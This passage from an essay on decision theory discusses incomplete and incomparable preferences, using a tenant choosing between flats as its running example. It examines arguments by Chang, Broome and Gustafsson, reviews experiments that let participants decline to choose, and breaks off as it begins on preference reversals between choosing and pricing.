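She prefers A+ to A because it scores higher in both columns. She has no preference between A and B because A is ahead in one column and B in the other, and the same is true of A+ and B. A large enough discount would still make the large flat comparable to B. If each further 20 euros off the rent added another 0.2 points, she would prefer the large flat once its rent fell by more than 120 euros, since it would then be ahead in both columns.

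In Aumann's own example, someone prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and has to choose between a cup of cocoa and a lottery that gives her either coffee or tea. She takes the lottery if coffee is unlikely and the cocoa if coffee is likely, but there may be no exact probability at which she switches. Suppose tea is worth 10 and coffee 0 under both of her utility functions, and cocoa is worth 6 under one and 3 under the other. The lottery is then better under both functions if the chance of coffee is below 40%, and the cocoa is better under both if it is above 70%. Between those figures, she has no preference.

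Preferences of this kind never form a cycle, because every one of her utility functions would have to represent the cycle, and no utility function can. Her preferences are incomplete but still transitive.

Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that cycles could still arise because people often mistake an "almost better" option for a better one. An option is almost better than another if it ranks higher in nearly all of the fitting orderings. Suppose there are twenty flats and twenty fitting orderings. The first ordering runs from flat 1 to flat 20, and each of the others moves the top flat of the previous one to the bottom. Flat 1 ranks above flat 2 in nineteen orderings, flat 2 above flat 3 in nineteen, and so on, but flat 20 also ranks above flat 1 in nineteen. A person who ignored the one exception in each comparison would have cyclic preferences.

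### How a forced choice produces the cycle

The tenant cannot report a missing preference if she has to pick a flat. Suppose she tosses a coin whenever the question is about B. There are four equally likely results:

- She picks A over B and A+ over B. Her answers fit the ranking A+, A, B.
- She picks B over A and A+ over B. They fit the ranking A+, B, A.
- She picks B both times. They fit the ranking B, A+, A.
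- She picks A over B, and B over A+. Since she also prefers A+ to A, this is a cycle.

She therefore gives circular answers one time in four, always in the same direction, because the reverse cycle would require her to choose A over the cheaper A+. If she picks the larger flat over B 80% of the time, whatever its rent, the rate falls to 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If she settles on one flat and sticks to it, she gives no circular answers. So a person who gives few circular answers may still be unable to compare the options.

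An indifferent tenant would toss a coin only for A against B, so she would never produce a cycle. Repeating the question about A+ and B is therefore more informative than repeating the one about A and B, where a person would waver in either case. But a tenant who had a ranking, could not work out what it was, and guessed on both hard questions would also produce a cycle one time in four. Repetition alone cannot separate her from someone who has no ranking. (Experimenters can learn more by letting people decline to choose.)

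### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

Chang accepts that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. She holds that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. A series of sculptors could start with Michelangelo, get slightly worse at each step and end with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. This applies at each step back up the series, so Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo.

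Chang's argument looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that her reasoning relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang anticipated this objection and thinks she can answer it. The tenant's answers would look much the same whoever is right, because a small improvement to one of two options on a par also doesn't make it better than the other. The dispute matters more for whether the tenant can justify her choice. Chang thinks a choice is objectively rational only if some positive relation holds between the options, and parity is one such relation. Amartya Sen's looser standard allows any option that is not worse than any of the others, which would let the tenant take either flat.

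John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. Broome also argues that this vagueness rules out incomparability. If the rent on A fell one euro at a time until A was clearly better than B, nobody could name the euro at which it became better, so there must be borderline rents. If A and B were incomparable at the original rent, it would at first be false that either was better. At the borderline rents, it would still be false that B was better, but no longer false that A was. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. A would therefore be better at the borderline rents, which means they wouldn't be borderline.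 Since borderline rents plainly exist, Broome rejects the incomparability.

The collapsing principle has attracted many counterexamples. In one, a good cavalier must not be bald, and two cavaliers differ in no relevant way except their hair. The first is definitely not bald, and the second is a borderline case. It is false that the second is the better cavalier, but not false that the first is. The principle therefore implies that the first is definitely better, even though it is unclear whether the two men differ in the only respect that counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such cases weaken Broome's argument against incomparability. They do not affect the more modest suggestion that some hard comparisons are only vague. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats incomplete preferences and indeterminate ones as the two standard readings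 of the clarinettist's case. The table of scores could describe either. If the preferences are indeterminate, each column is one acceptable way of making "better" precise.

Ignorance is the hardest explanation to exclude. Donald Regan argued that a rational person in the tenant's position should conclude only that she is uncertain which flat is better. One reply is that uncertainty should not make her ignore the discount. Suppose she thinks A is equally likely to be worth 300 euros a month more to her than B or 300 euros less. On average the two flats are then worth the same, and A+ is worth 20 euros more, so she should always choose A+ over B. This is a good reply if she can put probabilities on what she would want with a better understanding of herself. Many people probably can't, and someone whose probabilities are vague could still waver.

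### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Raleigh objects that getting from "A+ is better than A" and "A and B are equal" to "A+ is better than B" requires a form of transitivity. Someone who is surer of completeness than of transitivity can reject transitivity instead. The tenant prefers neither A nor B, so by completeness she is indifferent between them. She prefers A+ to A, but not A+ to B, so transitivity fails. The three premises show that we must give up transitivity, completeness or the idea that a rational person could have such preferences, but not which one.

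In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) offered a proof that seemed to avoid the assumption. They supposed that A equals B, replaced B with A in the third premise, and derived the contradiction that A+ is not better than A. Raleigh answers that "equals" here means "is as good as", not "is the same thing as", so replacing an option with an equally good one already relies on the form of transitivity in question.

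Defenders of the argument can reply that being indifferent between two options just means that any small improvement to one would make you prefer it. But this settles the matter by definition, and Raleigh's opponent will ask why the tenant's attitude to A and B could not be a looser kind of indifference. A better reply is that completeness was always less plausible than transitivity. Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Raleigh leans weakly the same way, but insists that the case against completeness then rests on this judgement and not on the small improvement. The money pump argument against cyclic preferences cannot settle which rule to reject, because the versions that defend transitivity assume completeness. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact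 conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. They add that incomplete preferences need not make rational choice impossible, and that the threat to rational choice is arguably greater if the preferences are complete.

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue against incomparability. They claim that every comparative in ordinary language, including "better", follows the same rule. If two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other, where F can be "tall", "good" or any other such adjective. They think we need this rule to explain why certain inferences are obviously valid, and that denying it has absurd consequences. They also hold that anything good is better than anything that is not good, so if one flat is good and another is not, the two are comparable. This is awkward for anyone who thinks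 that two incomparable flats remain incomparable when one gets slightly worse, because a slight worsening can be enough to make a good flat no longer good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend incomparability against the arguments that rest on this principle.

In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl extend the rule to preference and choice. They concede that opponents may take the surprising results as further reason to reject the rule. If Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right, the tenant prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, even though she can't say which, but her answers to an investigator would still waver.

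*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents a newer objection. Its example involves whole lives, but the argument also works with flats. Suppose flat A+ is better than flat A, but neither can be compared with flat B. A landlord tosses a coin to assign flats to two tenants with the same tastes. Under the first scheme, both get A or both get B. Under the second, either the first tenant gets A+ and the second gets B, or the first gets B and the second gets A. The second tenant has an even chance of A or B under both schemes. The first tenant has the same chance of B, but would get A+ instead of A. The second scheme therefore seems better, on the principle that a lottery is better if it is better for one person and just as good for everyone else. Yet no outcome of the second scheme is better than any outcome of the first, because at least one tenant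 always has B in one and A or A+ in the other. Tarsney and colleagues hold that a lottery can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of its rival. If we accept both principles, we have to give up the assumption that neither A nor A+ can be compared with B.

A defender could resist by using the model with two utility functions. With the scores in the table, the tenants' combined total averages 10.0 points under the first scheme and 10.1 under the second, in both columns. The second scheme is therefore better, though none of its outcomes is. Each of its outcomes is better than an outcome of the first scheme in one column and worse in the other, and averaging over the coin toss cancels these differences. Anyone who accepts the model has to reject the principle about outcomes, which seems a real drawback but hardly an absurd one.

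### Exploiting someone who has incomplete preferences

If the tenant holds the lease on A+, a letting agent can offer her B in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and she may accept again. She has now given up A+ for the same flat at a higher rent without choosing against her preferences. This differs from the money pump against cyclic preferences, in which she wants to make every trade. Here she has no preference for either trade, so she might stop at B and the agent might gain nothing.

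Gustafsson tries to close this gap in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He assumes that making both trades is irrational if she knows about them in advance. He argues that the second trade cannot be the mistake, because A+ is no longer available by then and she doesn't prefer B to A, so the first trade must be. Whether that trade is rational cannot depend on what she does next, so she should refuse it even if she would have stopped at B. More generally, she should not give up an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and cannot lead to anything she prefers.

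He then turns this precaution against her. Suppose she holds the lease on A, and the agent announces four offers, any of which ends the business if she accepts it:

1. She pays 10 euros and keeps A.
2. She pays 20 euros and keeps A.
3. She swaps A for B at no charge.
4. She swaps A for B and pays 10 euros.

She can keep A for nothing by refusing all four offers. But she has no preference between A and B with a small fee, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B and a fee when she could have had B free, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B. So she would accept the third offer as a precaution. This means that at the second offer she is in effect choosing between B and paying 20 euros to keep A, and she might do either. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore end up paying 20 euros instead of 10, with no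 prospect of anything she prefers to keeping A for 10 euros, so she pays the 10 euros.

A tenant can avoid such losses by remembering which options she has refused and never accepting anything worse than one of them. If she refuses a free swap for B at the third offer, she won't pay for the same swap at the fourth, so it is safe to refuse the third. If she refuses to pay 10 euros to keep A at the first offer, she won't pay 20 later, so it is safe to refuse the first. Provided that her preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, this policy never makes her act against a preference, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open.

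The same policy would have protected her from the agent in the original money pump, if her circular answers came from forced choices between incomparable flats. She would pay ten euros for A+ and perhaps another ten for B, but would refuse to swap back to A because she had already given up A+. She would end up in a different flat with slightly less money, an outcome she does not consider worse than where she began.

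Gustafsson answers that only her preferences between the flats still on offer should guide her, because a rational person ignores options she can no longer have, just as she ignores money already spent. Broome disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that choosing law over music is also a decision against any less successful career in music, and that a person should stick to that decision unless she disowns her earlier choice. Chang adds that someone whose options are on a par can commit herself to one, and so create a reason to stay with it.

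The reply from memory still seems sound. Ignoring sunk costs makes sense when considering them would mean giving up something better, but the tenant gives up nothing by considering them.

### Experiments on hard cases

Messerli and Reuter tested whether ordinary people respond to hard choices as the argument assumes. They recruited participants online and asked 99 of them to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. Participants could answer that the first was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The researchers then added two days' holiday to the lawyer's job and asked again. Finally, they asked participants to compare the lawyer's job with and without the extra holiday. Another 97 people answered the same questions about jobs at two similar law firms.

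When people chose between two law firms, 84.7% of those who had first answered "neither" chose the firm that offered the extra holiday, as we would expect if they had been indifferent. When they chose between the lawyer and the artist, 42 people first answered "neither", and 33 of them gave the same answer after the holiday was added to the lawyer's job. Of these 33, 20 (60.6%) also said that the lawyer's job was better with the holiday than without it, and so accepted all three premises of the small-improvement argument. In a second experiment, people compared going out with friends once a week with doing sport once a week, and the improvement was one dollar. Of those who answered "neither" both times, 70.8% said that the improved option was better with the dollar than without it.

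Messerli and Reuter conclude that most people violate transitivity in hard cases, but "most" refers only to those who answered "neither" twice. Of the 99 people who compared the lawyer with the artist, 33 answered this way, and 20 of those showed the full pattern, which is not significantly more than chance. The rule they broke was also negative transitivity, rather than ordinary transitivity, which forbids cycles. Negative transitivity requires that if A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then A+ is not better than A. Anyone with a preference ordering obeys this rule, but a person with incomplete preferences can break it and still have transitive preferences in the ordinary sense.

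The researchers also considered whether participants had a ranking but didn't know it. People know quite well what an evening with friends or at the gym is like, so uncertainty about the facts is unlikely to explain the results of the second experiment. If the options had differed only very slightly in value, the improvement should have helped more people decide. This is reasonable evidence against a very small hidden difference, but a dollar would hardly help someone who is unsure about a large one.

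Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked whether the importance of the decision matters. This time participants named two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and the improvement was a 5% discount on one of them. In a further experiment, participants named two countries and imagined living in one of them for either one year or 25 years, and the improvement was an extra dollar a week. Some people still answered "neither" after the improvement. The table shows how many of them then said that the improved option was better than the original version of the same option.

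| Choice | Accepted the last premise |
|---|---|
| Two drinks | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Two events | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Two courses of study | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Two countries, one year | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Two countries, 25 years | 22 of 42 (52%) |

People broke negative transitivity more often when the decision was important, though the difference between one year and 25 years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). The improvement was also worth more in the more important decisions. A 5% discount saves a few cents on a drink and perhaps thousands of dollars on a degree, and a dollar a week comes to $52 in one year but $1,300 in 25. The choice between friends and sport doesn't fit this pattern easily either, since it is not very important but produced the highest rate of violations.

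Most people probably do see an advantage in a cheaper drink. When Reuter and Messerli asked a new group of 103 people only the last question, between 85% and 91% preferred the discounted option, so the earlier questions had evidently affected the answers. After deciding that the discount was too small to matter between two different drinks, people may have kept treating it as too small to matter at all. The low rates for drinks and events are therefore weak evidence that people regarded the options as equally good.

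Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people can compare such options at all. They asked 71 people who could not rank a career in law against one in architecture how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to choose one of the two. The average answer was about nine days. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing the holidays and not the career, so those who valued holidays more should have asked for fewer days. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.07) and took this as evidence for parity or something like it. But the model with several utility functions also predicts a correlation for options that are only roughly comparable. If the tenant cared twice as much about money, a discount of 60 euros would be enough instead of 120. The lack of correlation may be due more to how roughly people answer such questions than to parity.

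Chang and the philosopher Peter Schaber both argued that tossing a coin is fine between equally good options but inappropriate in a hard case. Reuter and Messerli found no such difference in people's judgements. Among people who found the choice of courses hard, 15 of 29 thought a coin toss appropriate, compared with 14 of 25 for whom the discount had settled it. The importance of the choice made more difference. For choosing where to spend a year, 75% accepted a coin toss, but only half did for choosing where to spend the next 25 years. These results suggest that many people would let chance settle a forced choice between options they cannot rank, although approving of a coin toss is not the same as answering at random.

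## Measuring incomparability by letting people decline to choose

If an investigator forces the tenant to choose between flats A and B, her answer doesn't show whether she preferred one or picked at random. An "I don't know" button lets her avoid guessing, but pressing it is also a choice, which she could make for several reasons. She may be indifferent between the flats, tired of the questionnaire, hoping to find out more before she commits herself, or happy to leave the choice to chance.

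When people are paid for their choices, the experimenter also has to decide what someone who declines to choose will receive. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, trace the first attempts to the 1980s, when Cohen, Jaffray and Said let people answer "I do not know" when comparing gambles with sure amounts of money. About 10% of participants showed indecision. The experimenter chose for anyone who gave this answer, so it was just as attractive to people who were indifferent or preferred not to decide as to people who did not know which option they preferred.

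### Paying people for a question they never see

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to remove these motives by paying people according to what their answers implied about a different choice. More than 1,300 people took part in their online experiments, 639 of them in the main one. The gambles' payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't, and another paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't. Participants compared each of these two with 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

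In one version, the researchers used a participant's answers to estimate how much risk she liked to take, ignoring every question she had answered with "I don't know". They then predicted which gamble she would choose from a pair she had never compared, and paid her according to that gamble. Stating a preference she really had made the prediction more accurate, while guessing when she had none could make it less accurate. A second version calculated payments differently and produced almost the same answers.

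In the main experiment, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, and they gave that answer to an average of only 3.3 questions out of 50. Across all participants, "I don't know" was the answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Participants called two gambles equally good slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between "the same" and "I don't know". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% said "the same" and less than 1% said "I don't know". They also tended to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs and "the same" about more similar ones. They didn't use "I don't know" to hurry through the questionnaire. It took them 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a firm preference, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

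A participant might be unable to compare two gambles because she doesn't know how likely a verb is, or because she doesn't know how much risk she wants to take. The second explanation fits the results better. Of the people unsure of the probability, 43% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still said it. This makes the experiment more relevant to the tenant, who knows the facts about both flats but not how much she cares about each of them.

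In another experiment, with 200 new participants, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs behind symbols, written here as x and y. Each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20, and the same symbol always meant the same amount. The first entry in each pair is the payoff if the word is not a verb.

| Comparison | Preferred one | Ranked them the same | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| (14, x) and (14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
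| (14, x) and (8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair of complicated formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair of complicated formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

This time, 76% said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the 39% in their main experiment is a lower bound, and that more complicated choices would reveal more incompleteness. But most of these participants probably lacked information or didn't want to do the arithmetic, and would have had a preference if they had seen the amounts. The result shows that people press the button when they have a good reason to, which makes the low 3% rate in the main experiment more believable, at least for simple gambles.

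Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the method does not guarantee that honest answers are in a participant's interest, and that someone who would most like a random mixture of two gambles cannot say so. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that a participant with unusual beliefs about the payment method could gain by answering dishonestly, but they found no sign that people did. Of those who never said "I don't know", 91% said this was because they always preferred one gamble, and about 1% or fewer said that they distrusted the method or didn't know what the answer would lead to.

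### What changes when people have to choose

The same 639 people also answered every question in a forced version with only two possible answers, which some saw first and others saw second. Everyone compared the two main gambles with each other and with all the rest, so the researchers could check each set of three for transitivity.

In the forced version, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of firm preferences in the unforced version. Part of this gap arises because the lower figure leaves out violations that involve indifference, such as ranking gamble A equal to B and B above C, but C above A. Including these raises the unforced rate to 3.3%. The remaining difference is small but statistically significant, even though people who can give four answers have more ways to contradict themselves.

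Nielsen and Rigotti say that incompleteness and indifference can explain about a third of the violations in the forced version. They base this on the 29% of violations that included a comparison for which the person had answered "the same" or "I don't know" when free to do so. But 22% of the choices that satisfied transitivity also included such a comparison. These figures imply that the violation rate was about 5.2% when such a comparison was involved and 3.7% when it wasn't. If the first rate had been as low as the second, there would have been about 9% fewer violations, which is much less than a third.

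Letting people decline therefore removes some violations of transitivity but leaves many. The remaining violations are a problem for theories in which people's real preferences are incomplete but always transitive. Dembo and colleagues found departures from both rules in their budget experiment, and point out that most theories relax one rule and keep the other. Theorists have shown that preferences can coherently break both, but nobody has tested such a model against data.

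### Whether reversals reveal hidden incompleteness

Some participants may have had no preference without realising it. Nielsen and Rigotti compared the two versions of each question and found that people reversed 14% of their firm preferences, ranking one gamble higher in the unforced version but choosing the other in the forced version. They call this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. By this measure, 95% of participants had incomplete preferences, or 98% if we also count those who said "I don't know".

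We can learn very little from the 95% figure, because each person had about 45 chances to reverse a firm preference. If everyone had a complete and stable preference ordering but reversed 14% of their answers through random slips, only about one person in a thousand would answer all 45 questions without a reversal. At half that rate, 96% of people would still reverse at least one answer.

Slips at this rate are quite plausible. By the formula for repeated questions, a person who slips on just under 8% of answers contradicts herself 14% of the time, and a similar slip rate could explain the median result in the holiday questionnaire. Participants also made errors where incomparability was impossible. Some gambles paid more than the alternative whatever the word turned out to be, yet participants favoured the better gamble in only 89% of unforced answers.

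Nielsen and Rigotti also support their interpretation with a correlation. When more people answered "I don't know" to a question, other people reversed their preferences on it more often, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two main gambles. This shows that some comparisons are harder than others, but not why. People also make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, and a slight change in their attitude to risk is more likely to reverse a close comparison. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data cannot separate incompleteness from random choice. It seems safer to rely on the 39% who said they didn't know, and to treat the amount of hidden incompleteness as unknown.

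### Paying to postpone a choice

People can also press "I don't know" carelessly if it costs them nothing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues therefore charged a small fee for declining. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw 26 menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. For example, the wireless headset came from a less familiar brand. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed that choice lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

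An indifferent participant has no reason to postpone, because she could pick either headset and keep the fee. The researchers also considered whether people were paying to learn more about the headsets. Participants in the first experiment could try out the headsets before their final choice, while those in the second learned nothing new but postponed about as often. Across both experiments, 35% of those who could postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed nearly half of their choices.

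Of the people who could postpone, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. However, people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues allowed for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus. About 10% of the simulated people were consistent when they skipped the menus that real participants had postponed, and almost none were when they had to choose from all 26. Subtracting these shares leaves 61% and 57%, which narrows the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

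The results of a personality questionnaire are more persuasive. The table shows how many people were fully consistent among those with the lowest and highest scores for indecisiveness.

| | Most decisive third | Most indecisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could postpone | 72% | 78% |

Forcing a choice made almost no difference to decisive people but a large difference to indecisive people, as we would expect if some indecisive people had no preference to report. But indecisive people may also have postponed more often, which would have left them fewer choices to get wrong.

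In the first experiment, 58 people paid the fee to postpone at least once when the menu had only one headset and there was nothing to decide. The researchers excluded them, which left 86 people in the group that could postpone. They report that the main results hold with the 58 included, but so many people postponing without a real choice suggests that misunderstanding or a habit of putting things off can look like incomparability. The effect of being able to postpone may also depend on the type of option. In a further experiment with money lotteries, people who could postpone were no more consistent overall than people who couldn't.

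### Telling indifference from indecision

A fee for postponing discourages indifferent people from declining, but it does not identify them. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, addressed this by letting people choose more than one option. His 273 participants saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 in total. One menu was then selected at random. A person who had chosen every pair on it received one of them at random and kept her full cash payment of £2.40. A person who had chosen only some of the pairs could now pick one of those, also at no cost. In one of the two groups, people could also postpone their choice for a small fee.

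An indifferent person would therefore choose both options, while someone who couldn't compare them might pay to postpone. But someone who can't compare two options might also choose both and let chance decide. Gerasimou's method can still identify her from her other choices. Suppose the tenant selects both flats when offered A and B, and both when offered A+ (A at a lower rent) and B, but only A+ when offered A+ and A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would have chosen A+ alone over B. Her choices make sense if she can't compare B with either A or A+, and selects every flat unless a better one is available.

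When the menu had two pairs of cards, people in the group that could postpone chose one pair 75% of the time, chose both 14% of the time and postponed the remaining 12%. People who could not postpone chose both slightly more often (16%), perhaps because some of them would have preferred to postpone. Perfect consistency was rare in both groups but more common in the group that could postpone (13% against 4%).

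Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's choices. In the group that could postpone, he found a good match for 74 of the 135 people, meaning that no more than about five of their choices departed from a perfect fit. A complete preference ordering fit 30 of them best, and incomplete preferences fit the other 44 best. Most of those 44 regarded some pairs of options as equally good and could not compare other pairs.

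This is useful evidence that the two attitudes differ in practice as well as in theory, but it is much less reliable for diagnosing any one person. When Gerasimou analysed the first and second halves of the session separately, the same type of preferences best matched the choices in both halves and overall for only 15 of the 74 people. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences to a complete ordering, possibly because they worked out what they wanted during the session, but eight moved in the opposite direction.

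### Leaving the choice to chance

Other researchers treat willingness to randomise as a sign of incomplete preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times, and about 70% changed their answers between repetitions. Many were also willing to pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them, so at least some of the changes were deliberate.

In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people a list of choices between a fixed gamble and an alternative that improved from row to row. In each row, people could pick one option or set the odds of receiving each. Between 50% and 75% of people randomised over a range of rows in a way that could reflect incomplete preferences. Someone with complete preferences could be indifferent in one row at most, because the alternative improves with each row. But Agranov and Ortoleva pointed out that these people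 might have had complete preferences and liked the mixture better than either option.

People can sensibly prefer a mixture of two options to either one. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you can bet on either colour. If you toss a coin to choose the colour, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may strictly prefer the coin toss to either bet without having any difficulty comparing the three.

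Cettolin and Riedl (2019) used willingness to pay to tell these motives apart. Their participants chose between a bet with unknown odds and a series of lotteries with known odds, and could also leave the choice to a random device. About half did so more than once. In a follow-up experiment, half of the people who had repeatedly randomised always refused to pay a small amount to do so, while about a third always paid. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that the first group had incomplete preferences and the second liked to randomise. This assumes that someone with complete preferences who repeatedly randomises would pay something to do so, but a person who liked randomising only slightly might also refuse.

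Halevy and colleagues avoid this assumption. In their experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could also randomise between the two bets. For each bet, they stated the range of winning chances over which they would accept a coin toss between the bet and a lottery with that chance. Suppose someone gives the range 45% to 55% for both bets, so that a lottery with a 54% chance of winning is inside both ranges. If her preferences are complete, she must think, for each bet, that a coin toss between that bet and this lottery is at least as good as the lottery itself.

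Now suppose she tosses another coin to decide between these two arrangements. She then has a one-in-two chance of ending up with the lottery and a one-in-four chance of each bet. One of the two bets must win, so her overall chance of winning is

½ × 54% + ¼ × 100% = 52%.

Many theories of choice under uncertainty assume that if two options are each at least as good as a third, a coin toss between them is too. Under that assumption, she would have to regard a 52% chance of winning as at least as good as a 54% chance of the same prize. No sensible complete preference ordering allows this. The contradiction disappears if she cannot compare the bets with the lottery, because accepting the coin toss did not mean she thought it at least as good.

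Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fitted the standard theory of expected utility. Many of the others didn't fit even much broader theories of complete preferences. These choices are better evidence of incompleteness than a willingness to toss a coin, but they are about uncertain beliefs. Everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape and only had trouble judging which it was, whereas the tenant can see both flats clearly and doesn't know which she wants.

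In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations for why people mix options: random variation in choice, incomplete preferences and a liking for mixtures. He found that random variation explained most of the mixing. The other two explanations each had some support but accounted for only a small share. A range of randomisation is therefore weak evidence of incomparability unless the experimenter has ruled out the other explanations.

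### Ranges in which people are unsure

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked about uncertainty more directly. Their participants compared a gamble with a list of guaranteed amounts of money that rose in small steps. For each amount, they said whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. Someone might be sure she preferred the gamble to 4 euros and sure she preferred 7 euros to the gamble, but unsure about amounts in between. Across all the questions, 87% of participants were unsure at least once.

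Participants who were unsure also had to name the amount at which they would switch from the gamble to the money, so that the researchers could pay them. Only this amount affected their payment. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that a person could therefore report any range around her switching point and be paid the same, so she had no financial reason to report the range accurately. The ranges may well be honest, but one person may say "unsure" at the slightest doubt and another only when he has no idea which option he prefers. Researchers who used such ranges to explain preference reversals between choosing and pricing have had mixed results.

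### What forced comparisons conceal about conflicted people

Computer scientists have run into the same problem because they often use forced comparisons to learn how people want automated systems to make decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options. She might want both to save as many lives as possible and to protect her family. If she has to choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving her mother, these priorities conflict and she may be unable to decide. Neither priority gives her a reason to choose between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. A forced answer hides both her indecision and whether it came from conflict or indifference.

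Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved such conflicts in different ways, for example by choosing at random or by always following one priority. A learner with the wrong model of how they did this made large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the learner often needed far fewer questions to work out their priorities, even if people gave the same answer for conflict and indifference. A report of conflict is informative because it shows that opposing considerations are both strong. The simulations show what an investigator could gain from honest reports of indecision, but not how honestly real people would report it.

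They also describe a problem that an "I don't know" button may not solve. Some priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions, such as the wish that a rule not harm one group more than others. Someone with this priority can't say whom to save in one case without knowing what happens in the others. If she has to judge the cases one at a time, her answers may look inconsistent even though her view of the whole pattern is clear.

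### Choosing a design

To find out whether the tenant's cycle comes from incomparable flats, an investigator could offer her four answers: she prefers the first flat, she prefers the second, they are equally good, or she can't say. The investigator can adapt Nielsen and Rigotti's payment method by promising to recommend a flat based on her answers and to ignore any question she answers with "I can't say". This gives her a reason to state the preferences she has without inventing others.

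The investigator should ask each question twice, with other questions in between, and later repeat them all without letting the respondent decline to choose. If incomparability explains the cycle, the respondent should consistently prefer A+ to A and say that she can't compare either of them with B. Her forced answers should then vary mainly on the questions that involve B. If she calls A and B equally good, her choice between A+ and B tests that answer, because someone indifferent between A and B would choose A+, the cheaper flat. If she states three firm preferences that form the same cycle both times, incomparability is a less likely explanation, though she may still lack a preference without realizing it.

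A few questions with obvious answers help identify people who answer carelessly. The investigator can ask the tenant to compare a flat with itself, or with an identical flat at a much lower rent. Someone who often says "I can't say" to such questions is probably bored or confused, and her other refusals mean little. If real money is at stake, a small fee for declining also helps, provided that people learn nothing new by waiting.

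Some designs produce results that are hard to interpret. If the experimenter tosses a coin for everyone who declines, people who like randomising will decline too. If a single button covers both "equally good" and "I can't say", researchers can't tell the two answers apart. Comparing the consistency of people who answered every question with that of people who skipped the hard ones is also misleading, unless the researchers correct for the difference in the number of answers. The share of people who declined at least once means little on its own, since it tends to rise with the length of the questionnaire. The share of comparisons they declined is more informative, especially if the researchers also report which ones.

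## How the way of asking shapes the preference

So far, the tenant has been asked to compare two flats directly. An investigator could also ask her to price each flat separately, and then rank the flats by her prices. If she has a preference ordering and reports it accurately, both methods should give the same ranking. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance, and they have known for more than fifty years that people often violate it.

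### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

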